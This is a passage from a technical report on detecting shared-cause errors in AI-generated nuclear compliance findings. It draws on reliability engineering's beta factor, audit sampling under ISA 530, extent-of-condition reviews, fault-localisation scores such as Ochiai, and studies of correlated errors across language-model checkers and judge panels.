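Engineers use the beta factor, β, to estimate how often shared causes will defeat a backup. An NRC handbook on modelling plant risks splits the probability that a component fails, *Q*, into two parts:

*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*

The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers failures from causes it shares with its duplicates. In the earlier example, two pumps each fail once in a hundred attempts. If β is 10%, a shared cause disables both in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of attempts, and separate failures coincide in only 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008. Both pumps therefore fail about once in 925 attempts instead of once in 10,000. A third identical pump would barely help, because in this model a shared cause disables the whole group.

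Published values of beta vary widely. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and proposed values two to four times as high as those in an earlier industry handbook. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) analysed failures at US nuclear plants using the alpha factor, which is closely related to beta but counts failure events instead of failed components.

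| Equipment | Share of failures from shared causes | Earlier value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure safety valves | 11% | 5% | Hauge and colleagues |
| Emergency and process shutdown valves | 12% | 5% | Hauge and colleagues |
| Gas and fire detectors | 15% | 7% | Hauge and colleagues |
| Fire dampers | 20% | 5% | Hauge and colleagues |
| Pairs of nuclear plant components, all types | 2% | 4% | Ma and Kvarfordt |
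| Pairs of cooling-water intake screens clogged in extreme conditions | 15% | – | Ma and Kvarfordt |

The chance that a failure is shared depends on its cause as well as on the equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the starting estimates are two to three times higher for environmental causes than for all causes together, and about half as high for faults inside a component.

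There are three reasons not to apply a figure from this table, such as 10%, to AI-generated findings. Beta describes a group of duplicates, and findings rarely duplicate each other. Beta also assumes that a shared cause makes every member of the group fail, but a superseded standard makes a finding wrong only if the relevant clause has changed. Finally, the hardware figures come from years of recorded failures, and compliance findings have no comparable record.

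Engineers hesitate to apply hardware ratios to software. Ma and colleagues recommend including each dependency explicitly in the risk model when a single digital failure can affect many components. The equivalent for compliance findings is to record each standard, table or instruction that a finding depends on.

### Sampling 2,000 findings

Suppose an AI tool has produced 2,000 findings for a licence application. Sixty of them are based on the second edition of S-40, but the licence requires the third. The third edition changed the clauses behind 40 of those findings, so those 40 are wrong and the other 20 are still right. Another 10 findings are wrong for unrelated reasons.

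A reviewer checks a random sample of 100 findings. The chance that the sample contains none of the forty is:

(1960 × 1959 × … × 1861) / (2000 × 1999 × … × 1901) ≈ 0.13

So the reviewer has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the forty errors. The chance would be the same if each error had a different cause, because why a finding is wrong doesn't affect whether it is drawn at random.

A reviewer who checks findings one at a time will probably see some of the wrong ones but may not see that they share a cause. Stein's claim that common-cause errors would remain invisible in this kind of review therefore needs qualifying. There are also other ways a shared cause can make a review less effective than it appears.

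### Correcting only the errors that turn up

On average, the sample contains two of the forty wrong findings. If the reviewer corrects only those two, about 38 remain, and the share of wrong findings in the file falls only from 2.5% to about 2.4%.

The same number of errors would remain if the forty were unrelated. But when they share a cause, either of the two errors found is a clue to the rest, and a reviewer who checks findings one at a time doesn't use it.

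A shared error is easier to miss when several people split the review. Suppose ten reviewers check ten findings each, and exactly two of those 100 findings are among the forty that share the error. The chance that the same person gets both is 9 in 99, or about 9%. Usually, two reviewers will each correct what looks like an isolated mistake and have no reason to tell each other.

### Blind spots that cover every error

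So far we have assumed that the reviewer recognises every wrong finding in the sample. Suppose instead that the reviewer recognises each of the forty wrong findings only half the time. If the misses are independent, as they might be when the reviewer is tired, the chance of recognising at least one in the sample is about 64%.

But the misses may also share a cause. A reviewer who doesn't know about the third edition will approve every finding that follows the second edition. If half of all reviewers know about it and half don't, the chance of spotting at least one error is half of 87%, or about 44%. A reviewer still spots one error on average in each case, but when the misses share a cause, reviewers who don't know about the third edition find none and the rest find about two.

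Reading more findings doesn't solve this problem. If the reviewer read all 2,000 findings and missed each error independently, the chance of missing all forty errors would be about one in a trillion. With the blind spot, the chance would still be one in two.

Auditors distinguish between these two kinds of risk. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit sampling, defines sampling risk as the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a test of the whole population. Non-sampling risk covers every other reason for a wrong conclusion, such as misinterpreting the evidence or failing to recognise an error. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

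This also limits what a team can learn from inserting errors into a draft. A detection rate of 50% could mean that each reviewer misses half of the errors at random, or that half the reviewers miss all errors of one kind. The team has to compare individual reviewers' results to tell which.

### Sampling whole sections

Reviewers often prefer to check whole sections, because they only have to learn the subject once. But findings in the same section may rely on the same documents and skill module, so they tend to be right or wrong together. A hundred findings from ten sections therefore provide less information than a hundred drawn from the whole file.

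Survey statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of findings checked, *m* is the number from each section, and ρ is the correlation between findings in the same section. A correlation of 0 means that they are no more alike than findings from different sections, and 1 means that they are all right or all wrong together. For ten sections of ten findings and a correlation of 0.5:

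effective sample size = 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

Suppose the reviewer finds no errors. For *n* independent findings, the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives about 3% for 100 findings and about 15% for 18, though the second figure is approximate. In a file of 2,000 findings, a clean result could be consistent with about 300 wrong findings instead of about 60.

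The 87% chance of seeing at least one of the forty errors also depends on selecting individual findings at random. Suppose the file has 200 sections of ten findings each, and the forty errors fill four sections because only those deal with the clauses that changed. A reviewer who checks ten random sections has a 19% chance of choosing at least one of the four. If the forty errors were in forty different sections, the chance of choosing a section with an error would be about 90%.

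Auditing standards discourage this kind of sample. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530 (Updated October 2022)* (2022), the Irish version of the same standard, explains that neighbouring items in most populations resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere. An auditor may have good reasons to examine a block, but a block is rarely a suitable basis for conclusions about the whole population. Choosing every fiftieth item can also produce an unrepresentative sample if the population has a pattern that repeats at the same interval. For example, if every fiftieth item were a section summary, the sample might contain only summaries.

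### Relying on past performance

Suppose the tool has completed ten projects of 2,000 findings each, and nobody has found an error caused by a superseded standard. If the 20,000 findings were independent, it would be implausible that more than about 0.015% of them had such an error.

But this kind of error depends on events that affect a whole project, such as a new edition appearing shortly before the work begins, so the record contains only ten trials. If such events affected one project in twenty, there would still be a 60% chance of ten clean projects in a row. By the same 95% standard, ten clean projects are compatible with events that affect up to about one project in four.

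Hardware records have the same weakness. The NRC's handbook gives the example of a design fault that tends to disable several components at once but has rarely occurred. Published estimates are based on observed failures, so they would understate this tendency. Ma and colleagues count an average of 32.8 common-cause events a year at US nuclear plants in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but having fewer events makes the remaining risk harder to estimate.

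Averages can also hide large differences between sites. Hauge and colleagues found that some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had far too many. Staff at an installation with none would have had little reason to worry, and a compliance team whose last ten projects went well would be in the same position.

After one component fails, engineers usually test its duplicates. The NRC doesn't let analysts treat a successful test as proof that the risk from a shared cause has gone, because a component that works today might still have failed in the same event. A correct compliance finding, however, stays correct until the requirement or the facts change. Careful checks can therefore confirm that the other findings in a file are correct, but the tool may still make the same mistake on the next project.

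### Isolated and systematic errors under ISA 530

Financial auditors have long had to decide whether an error in a sample is isolated or part of a pattern. ISA 530 calls an isolated error an anomaly, meaning one that is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population. It has no special term for a systematic error, but it discusses errors that share a feature, such as a location, product line or time period.

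The FRC's version requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every error they find and to consider its effect on other parts of the audit. What happens next depends on the result:

| | Isolated error (anomaly) | Errors with a common feature |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must show | With a high degree of certainty, that the error doesn't affect the rest of the population | Nothing further, because auditors treat errors as representative by default |
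| Further work | Extra tests to obtain that certainty | The auditor may identify every item with the feature and test those too |
| Estimating the total | The auditor may leave the error out of the projection, but must still consider its effect if nobody corrects it | The auditor projects the errors in the sample to the population |
| Other concerns | The standard considers anomalies "extremely rare" | The errors may be deliberate and could indicate fraud |

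An auditor who wants to call an error a one-off therefore has to show that it is. A compliance reviewer who corrects two findings and assumes the rest are fine is treating those errors as one-offs, usually without evidence.

In the example, suppose the sample contains two of the forty and no other errors. Projecting 2 errors in 100 to the whole file gives an estimate of 40, which is close to the true total of 50. The estimate shows that the file needs more work, but not which findings are wrong. If the reviewer investigates the cause and discovers that both errors rest on the second edition, checking the 60 findings that used that edition will reveal all forty. That requires a list of which findings used which edition, which trace records can provide.

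When auditors test amounts of money, they must project the errors found in the sample onto the whole population. When they test whether staff followed a procedure, the sample's error rate already serves as the estimate for the population. Findings of "met" or "not met" are more like the results of procedure tests.

The standard also covers items that the auditor can't test, for example because the documents are lost. If no suitable alternative test is possible, the item counts as an error. A compliance team could apply the same rule to a finding whose source document nobody can find.

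If the estimated total is more than the auditor can tolerate, the sample no longer provides a reasonable basis for conclusions about the population. The auditor can then carry out more tests, or ask the organisation's managers to look for further errors and correct them. ISA 530 applies to audits of financial statements, so people reviewing a reactor licence don't have to follow it, but its rule about investigating causes would still be sensible to adopt.

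### When one-at-a-time review is enough

Reviewing findings individually works well when errors are scattered. The ten unrelated errors in the example have ten different causes, so understanding one reveals nothing about the other nine. Grouping the findings by source or instruction wouldn't put these errors in the same group, so somebody has to compare each finding with its evidence.

A complete review can also remove common-cause errors without anybody noticing the cause. A reviewer who knows the third edition well and reads all 2,000 findings could correct all 40, one by one. However, at 15 minutes per finding, the full review would take 500 hours, whereas checking only the 60 findings that rest on the second edition would take 15 hours. If nobody reported the cause, the tool would also repeat the mistake in the next application.

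Findings that matter to safety also deserve individual attention, as in Stein's independent checks. If the coolant temperature limit is wrong, it matters little to the plant's safety whether the error is isolated or one of forty. Nuclear review also has several layers, from staff analysis to management oversight, and Stein notes that each can catch errors that an earlier one missed.

Expert judgement is still necessary after a reviewer finds a shared cause. Of the 60 findings based on the second edition, 20 are right. A team that automatically changed all 60 from "met" to "not met" would correct 40 errors and introduce 20 new ones. A reviewer has to compare each finding with the third edition and decide whether the change in wording affects it.

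## Using trace records to locate a shared cause

In an extent-of-condition review, nuclear engineers look for other cases of a known problem. A compliance team can do the same with trace records by listing what a wrong finding depended on and rechecking the other findings that depended on the same things.

### Extent-of-condition reviews

The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022), a manual for nuclear plant inspectors, distinguishes extent of condition from extent of cause. Extent of condition is how widely the problem exists in other equipment, processes or staff performance. Extent of cause is the potential for the root cause to exist elsewhere.

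In the example of 2,000 findings, 60 are based on the second edition of standard S-40, although the licence requires the third. Reviewers would use an extent-of-condition search to look for every finding based on the second edition, and an extent-of-cause search to find out how that edition got into the search index. If nobody compares the index with the licence's list of standards, other standards in the index may be out of date too.

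The NRC expects a root cause to be something without which the problem would not have occurred, whose correction will prevent both this problem and similar ones, and which is specific enough for the operator to correct. "The AI made a mistake" is too vague to qualify. "The index contained the second edition" is specific, but replacing the file would not prevent the same problem with the next edition. "No step compares the index with the licence" qualifies because adding that step would also prevent the problem with later editions.

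EFCOG's *Extent Of Condition Evaluations* (2006), guidance from contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, gives a similar example with hardware. If a piece of electrical equipment is unsafe because nobody kept it up to current standards, reviewers check all similar equipment on the site. If they find many more cases, they may need to re-examine the site's maintenance requirements in general.

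EFCOG recommends considering such a review for every identified issue, with more effort for more serious ones. It also warns against treating the work as a fixed checklist. Sometimes people can't identify the cause until they know how far the problem extends, and they may have to return to an earlier step if they learn something new during the repair.

When a plant's performance has declined only slightly, NRC inspectors mainly review and challenge the operator's own analysis. After a greater decline, they must assess the extent of condition independently, to make sure the operator has not defined it too narrowly. For serious errors, a compliance team could likewise ask someone other than the person who wrote the correction to decide how far to search.

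### From one wrong finding to the rest

Suppose a reviewer questions F-812, an invented finding: "The relief valves meet requirement R-52, because the operator tests them every two years." The model took the two-year interval from the second edition of S-40, but the third edition requires a yearly test. The review then has six steps:

1. Confirm the error. The reviewer checks that the licence requires the third edition and that its yearly test applies to relief valves.
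2. Search backwards. The trace record of F-812 lists a valve test record, the second edition of S-40, a skill module on inspections, search index 31 and the model version. Each of these is a candidate cause.
3. Search forwards from each candidate. Three findings used the valve test record, 60 used the second edition, 400 used the skill module, and all 2,000 used the same index and model version.
4. Recheck the findings that share the likeliest candidate. The reviewer compares the 60 findings with the third edition and discovers that 40 are wrong.
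5. Correct the cause. The team replaces the second edition in the index and adds a comparison between the index and the licence.
6. Rerun the 60 findings. Because a reviewer has just checked them all, the team can see whether the tool now gets the 40 right without spoiling the other 20. It also corrects anything built on the 40, such as section summaries.

The backward search should cover the whole process, because the fault often comes before the model writes anything. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,500 runs of five retrieval-augmented generation systems. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% had at least one earlier fault, such as a search that missed the relevant passage.

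More than a third of the runs with a fault still produced a correct answer, so a team shouldn't rule out a candidate cause just because some of the findings that used it are correct.

Naveed and colleagues also built RAGLog, a tool that detects faulty stages from a run's logs. Its F1 score was 0.73 out of 1, and it cost about half a cent per run, or roughly $10 for 2,000 findings. It examines each run separately, so a team would still have to compare results across runs to find a shared cause.

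Once an error has spread through later steps, its origin is hard to find. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults in the work of AI agents that searched for information in several steps, and let the agents continue. They then tested methods for identifying the faulty step.

The two more useful methods were having a model read the record and repairing one step at a time to see whether the answer improved. Both had access to the correct answer, but they identified the right step in only 25% to 48% of failures where a search at the second or third step had returned nothing, irrelevant documents or misleading evidence. A backward search therefore produces a list of possible causes that the team still has to test.

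The evidence links may also be incomplete. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that roughly half of the sources that language models cited for their answers were not verifiable, meaning that the cited text alone did not reproduce the answer. The backward search should therefore include every passage the model received, not just those it cited.

The forward search works only if someone can query all the records together. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that organisations often have the necessary information, such as versions of code and settings, but keep it separate from their fault-monitoring systems. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a tool for checking clinical trial reports that links each finding to the check or review rule that produced it. If a rule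 proved faulty, a team could use those links to list the findings it had affected.

### A small real case

Nobody appears to have published a test of this procedure on AI-generated compliance findings. The closest case is a small one from a research project. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a program that used a language model to answer questions about manufacturers from information on their websites. Two earlier experiments had each reported answers to all 20 questions.

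A researcher then noticed that the model had given "prior knowledge" as the source of an answer, although it was supposed to use only the web pages. This raised doubts about the earlier experiments. The project had kept every answer, so the researcher could check the earlier answers without running the program again.

The check showed that the program had counted any response as an answer, including "not visible on this page". Only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other were based on evidence. The researcher corrected the program in four places and reran both experiments, each of which then produced 18 evidence-based answers. The old counting rule had also made the program stop exploring websites too early, so correcting it improved the answers as well as the count.

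The whole process took three days. Saboia Moreira and Sweet were reporting on their own tool, and the researcher found non-answers by searching for typical phrases, so could have missed some. The case shows that saved records can make such a review possible, but not how often one would succeed.

### Ranking candidates with the Ochiai score

Rechecking the 400 findings that used the skill module would take 100 hours, compared with 15 for the 60 based on the second edition. With only one known error, a team has little basis for choosing between these two possible causes, but with several it can rank them by how closely each matches the pattern of errors.

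Software engineers use this approach to locate faults in code. They run many tests and record which parts of the program each test executes. A part becomes more suspicious if failing tests often execute it and passing tests rarely do. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) gives the formula for a widely used measure, the Ochiai score. Applied to findings, it is:

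Ochiai score = *a* / √((*a* + *b*) × (*a* + *c*))

Here *a* is the number of wrong findings that used the candidate, *b* is the number of wrong findings that did not, and *c* is the number of right findings that did. The formula multiplies the total number of wrong findings by the total number of findings that used the candidate, takes the square root, and divides *a* by the result. A score of 1 means that every wrong finding used the candidate and no right finding did.

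Suppose the team has reviewed 200 of the 2,000 findings and found 5 wrong, including F-812:

| Candidate | Reviewed findings that used it | Wrong findings among them | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second edition of S-40 | 6 | 4 | 4 / √(5 × 6) ≈ 0.73 |
| Valve test record | 1 | 1 | 1 / √(5 × 1) ≈ 0.45 |
| Skill module on inspections | 40 | 3 | 3 / √(5 × 40) ≈ 0.21 |
| Model version | 200 | 5 | 5 / √(5 × 200) ≈ 0.16 |

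The second edition ranks first among the possible shared causes, even though it doesn't explain the fifth error and two of the findings that used it are correct. If the five errors were spread at random across the 200 findings, the chance of at least four being among the six that used the second edition would be about one in 870,000. The team therefore has good reason to recheck all 60 findings that used this edition, and it will find the 40 errors among them.

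The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reports that experiments on software have found Ochiai more effective than other ranking scores. Results for AI systems are weaker. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), Ge, Xie and colleagues studied 184 failures of systems in which AI agents work together. They reran each failed task 20 times and compared the actions in failed and successful runs.

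| Method | Responsible agent ranked first | Responsible action ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 14% |
| Ochiai score | 54% | 22% |
| Formula designed for AI agents | 58% | 29% |

These figures count only the top-ranked candidate. A compliance team can check several, so a cause in second or third place would still be useful. The team can also compare findings it has already reviewed, whereas Ge and colleagues needed an average of 105 minutes per failure, mostly to rerun the tasks and process the logs. However, findings about different subjects are harder to compare than repeated runs of one task.

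### Data X-Ray and later work

The Ochiai score rates each candidate separately. *Data X-Ray* (Wang, Dong and Meliou, 2015) instead looks for the set of causes that best explains all the errors together. The method needs a list of items already labelled right or wrong, along with the properties of each item. The properties have several levels of detail, such as a web page and a table on that page. For compliance findings, the levels might be a standard, an edition and a clause.

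Items that share a property form a group, and a diagnosis is a set of groups that together contain every wrong item. Each group has a cost:

cost = log₂(1/α) + *w* log₂(1/ε) + *r* log₂(1/(1 − ε))

Here α is the probability, before looking at the data, that a group has a cause of errors. The group contains *w* wrong items and *r* right ones, and ε is the share that are wrong. The first term penalises long lists of causes, the second groups with low error rates, and the third groups with many right items. The best diagnosis is the one whose groups have the lowest total.

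The group of six findings based on the second edition has four wrong and two right, so ε is 2/3. With α at 0.1, as in the paper's experiments, its cost is 3.3 + 4 × 0.58 + 2 × 1.58 ≈ 8.8. Three possible explanations of the five errors then compare as follows:

| Diagnosis | Total cost |
|---|---|
| The second edition caused four errors, and the fifth has its own cause | 12.2 |
| All five errors have separate causes | 16.6 |
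| The model version, which every finding used, caused all five | 37.1 |

The method picks the shared edition, but the result depends on α. With α at 0.5, the value in the paper's worked example, five separate causes would have the lower score, 5.0 compared with 7.5 for the shared edition, so the method would treat the errors as unrelated. A team should try several values before trusting the answer.

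To save time, the algorithm starts with broad groups and replaces them with narrower ones if the error rate is 60% or less, or if the errors are unevenly spread. In this example, it might report the clauses that changed instead of the whole edition, provided the trace records link to clauses.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from the web. It returned a group of about 600 facts from one football website that contained the date 18 February 1986. All of them were wrong, because the webmaster had given every player that date of birth. Another group had about 700,000 facts containing the phrase "baseball coach", and 90% of them were wrong because the software had turned coaches of every sport into baseball coaches. The method found only the groups, and people then worked out the causes by looking at examples.

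In tests on five systems that extract facts from text, the best version of the method had an F1 score above 0.85 for identifying groups with a real cause. The researchers decided for themselves which groups were correct and looked only at groups that at least one tested method returned, so a cause that every method missed didn't lower the score. Between 49% and 71% of the extracted facts were wrong, compared with 2.5% of the findings in the example, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works when errors are rare.

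With Eugene Wu, Wang and Meliou later developed *QFix* (2016), which traces known errors in a database to the faulty update that caused them. In their example, an update assigns a 30% tax rate to the wrong range of incomes. A cleaning tool might correct each tax record, whereas QFix looks for the wrong income threshold in the update. Similarly, a compliance team might use a skill module's version history to trace several wrong findings to a particular change in the module.

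### Sampling by possible cause

So far the team has started from errors found in a random sample. It can also choose the sample to test each possible cause. Suppose a cause affects 20 of 2,000 findings. A random sample of 200 will include two of them on average, and has a 12% chance of including none.

To avoid this, the team can sort the findings by source document, instruction version and document type, and check a few from each group. The right number depends on how many errors the cause produces:

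| Share of the group that is wrong | Findings to check for at least a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 3 |
| Half | 5 |
| A quarter | 11 |

These numbers are for large groups, and a small group needs slightly fewer checks. If a file had 30 source documents, 15 instruction versions and 5 document types, three findings from each group would add up to at most 150 checks. The total would usually be lower, because one finding can count towards its source, its instruction version and its document type.

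Research on other kinds of extracted data supports sorting by these properties. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to collect measurements from scientific papers. They report that errors cluster by paper, by publication era, and by whether the value came from text, a table or a scanned image. In one case the software misread a paper's table labels, and in another it assigned a whole batch of records to a default material.

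*From OCR to Analysis* (2026) measured a similar effect in scanned historical texts by checking which names software identified differently after the text was corrected. This was 3.3 times as likely when the correction had split or merged words, and 2.6 times as likely for names in headers, footnotes or other areas outside the main text. A compliance team could therefore sample extra findings from scanned tables and footnotes.

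This kind of sample can't directly give the error rate for the whole file, because it includes too many findings from small groups. To estimate that rate, the team has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size or use a separate random sample.

### Limits of searching the records

The team can't use Ochiai scores to identify a cause that every finding shares. If all the findings used the same model version, its score is the square root of the error rate, √(5/200) ≈ 0.16 here. The score would be the same whether the model had caused all five errors or none. To tell the difference, the team needs findings made with another model.

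When only a few findings share a source or other feature, it can score high by chance. The valve test record scored 0.45 because the only reviewed finding that used it, F-812, was wrong. Any other source that only F-812 used would get the same score. Two errors can also be a coincidence. Suppose 100 tables each support two of the 200 reviewed findings. If the five errors are unrelated, there is about a 5% chance that at least one table will have both of its findings wrong, which would give it a score of 0.63. A team should check more findings from a small group before concluding that what they share caused the errors.

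Two causes can also mask each other. Suppose a misread table supports another six reviewed findings and makes four of them wrong, bringing the total to nine errors. The second edition's score falls from 0.73 to 0.54, and the table also scores 0.54. If one skill module governed exactly these 12 findings, it would score 0.77 and rank first, even though it caused none of the errors. The team could test this by checking other findings in the file that used the module without the second edition or the table. *FDG* (2021) applies the same idea to software by measuring how much each new test would help distinguish the suspected causes.

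Some scores are especially vulnerable because they assume a single fault. *Doric* (2018) explains that such a score ranks anything used by all failing tests above anything used by only some. In the original example, one unrelated error would make the score rank the model version above the second edition.

Reviewers' blind spots also distort the scores. If no reviewer knows about the third edition, the second edition will score zero. Comparing sources with one another doesn't always help because, as Manoj and colleagues point out, statistics alone can't separate a systematic error from the truth once the error is in the majority.

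A search can't return a cause that nobody recorded. If scanning software misread several tables but the process record doesn't include the software's version, the wrong findings may have no recorded property in common. The same can happen when errors come from false information that a model learned in training. When several errors look alike but share no field that explains them, the team should suspect a cause outside the record.

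## Checks for causes that trace records do not show

A language model's training can also cause errors. Suppose requirement R-71 calls for a "biannual" test of the emergency lighting, meaning twice a year, and the test log shows one test every two years. The model takes "biannual" to mean every two years and writes that the plant meets R-71. The finding links to the right requirement and log and quotes both exactly. If the model makes the same mistake elsewhere, those findings will cite other requirements and logs. The wrong findings share a model version, but all the correct ones share it too, so the trace records do not reveal the cause.

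One precaution is to have a second model check the finding, as INL's system can do for the sentences it flags. The second model will catch the mistake only if it interprets "biannual" correctly, so the check is less useful if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

### False agreement between two models

False agreement occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give its rate as:

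false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker wrongly accepts. The error correlation, ρ, measures how far the checkers tend to be wrong on the same claims, after allowing for how often each is wrong. If one checker accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and the correlation is 0.3, the rate is:

0.10 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218 ≈ 0.025

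Other correlations give very different results for the same two checkers:

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the better checker's errors that the other one exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% | None |

The rate can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts only 5% of false claims. A team that tested each model separately would learn the two error rates but not the correlation, so it wouldn't know which row applied.

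Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models from five families. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, entailment and film reviews. Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, partly because the models tended to answer yes. Adjusting for this tendency lowered the rate to 13.3%. The models' separate error rates accounted for 9.3 percentage points of the adjusted rate, and correlation between their errors accounted for the other 4.0.

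The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge each claim from a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Using the probes reduced false agreement to 9.1%. The probes were more accurate than the answers, but their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

Pairing models from different families did very little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn more by testing the pair it plans to use than by choosing models from two companies.

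Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A stronger checking model should make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be errors that the drafting model also makes.

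### Proving shared errors with opposite claims

To measure false agreement, people normally have to work out which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to prove some shared errors without this work. Each model separately judges two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one.

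In the paper's example of 100 pairs of statements, both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of these they also accept the true one. The test proves those 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, the models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks just like agreement on the truth.

The test would also miss the mistake about "biannual". Two models that shared it would accept "the log meets R-71" and reject "the log does not meet R-71", without contradicting themselves. After the adjustment for answering yes, the test detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. A team that finds no contradictions therefore can't conclude that its models share no errors.

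The two statements must also be negations of each other, such as "R-71 is met" and "R-71 is not met". The pair "R-71 is met" and "the file contains no evidence about R-71" would not work, because both are false if the log shows too few tests.

The probes can help reviewers decide where to look first for the errors that remain hidden. For each claim that both probes accepted, the researchers measured how close the less certain probe was to rejecting it. Among the tenth of these claims closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both probes accepted. A team can use this method only if it has access to the model's internal activity, as it would with an open-weight model.

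### Panels of many models

A larger panel of models adds less than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An entailment model does the same task when it checks a citation. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

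Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula that gives the effective size of a sample of whole sections:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation between pairs of judges. At the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79.

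The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and their answer was wrong on 9.1% of those.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as wrong may be defensible, and clear compliance questions might produce better results. But the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes on every dataset tested, and changing the prompt or temperature made little difference. Rewording the question and asking the same models again is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check.

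If every model in a panel is wrong about an item, choosing among their answers cannot produce the right one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) measured this all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, all the models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

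The correlation between pairs of models can't reveal the all-wrong rate. Here are two invented groups of three models, each of which answers 20 questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong in group A | Models that are wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | None | 3 |
| 5 to 20 | None | None |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair of models is wrong together on one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are identical. Yet at least one model in group A is right on every question, while every model in group B is wrong on question 1. Chen found that a common statistical model, fitted to every pairwise correlation among the 67 models, predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. A team has to measure the all-wrong rate directly, using cases with known answers.

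When a question lists possible answers, some model in a large panel will often guess correctly. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the answer options from questions in the same set, and no model was right on 10 of the 79 that could be fully scored. "Met" or "not met" is also a choice from a short list, so reviewers should compare the models' reasons as well as their conclusions.

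When all the models are wrong, their disagreement can still alert a reviewer if they answer in their own words, because they can be wrong in different ways. If they can only answer "met" or "not met", they must all give the same wrong answer.

It may be possible to choose a more varied panel of models without knowing any right answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used compression to compare the structure of 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. Two responses have similar structure if they compress much better together than apart. Pairs of models whose responses were less similar in structure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after allowing for the responses' length, characters and similarity in meaning, and for the models' accuracy.

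Five-model panels chosen for variety gave only about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally accurate panels (11.4 compared with 12.7 per 100 questions). The method could help a team shortlist models before testing them on its own cases.

None of these experiments used compliance findings, so their exact rates may not apply. But they give a team good reason not to assume that two models make independent errors.

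### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the answer that most programs give. If the programs fail independently, the majority should rarely be wrong.

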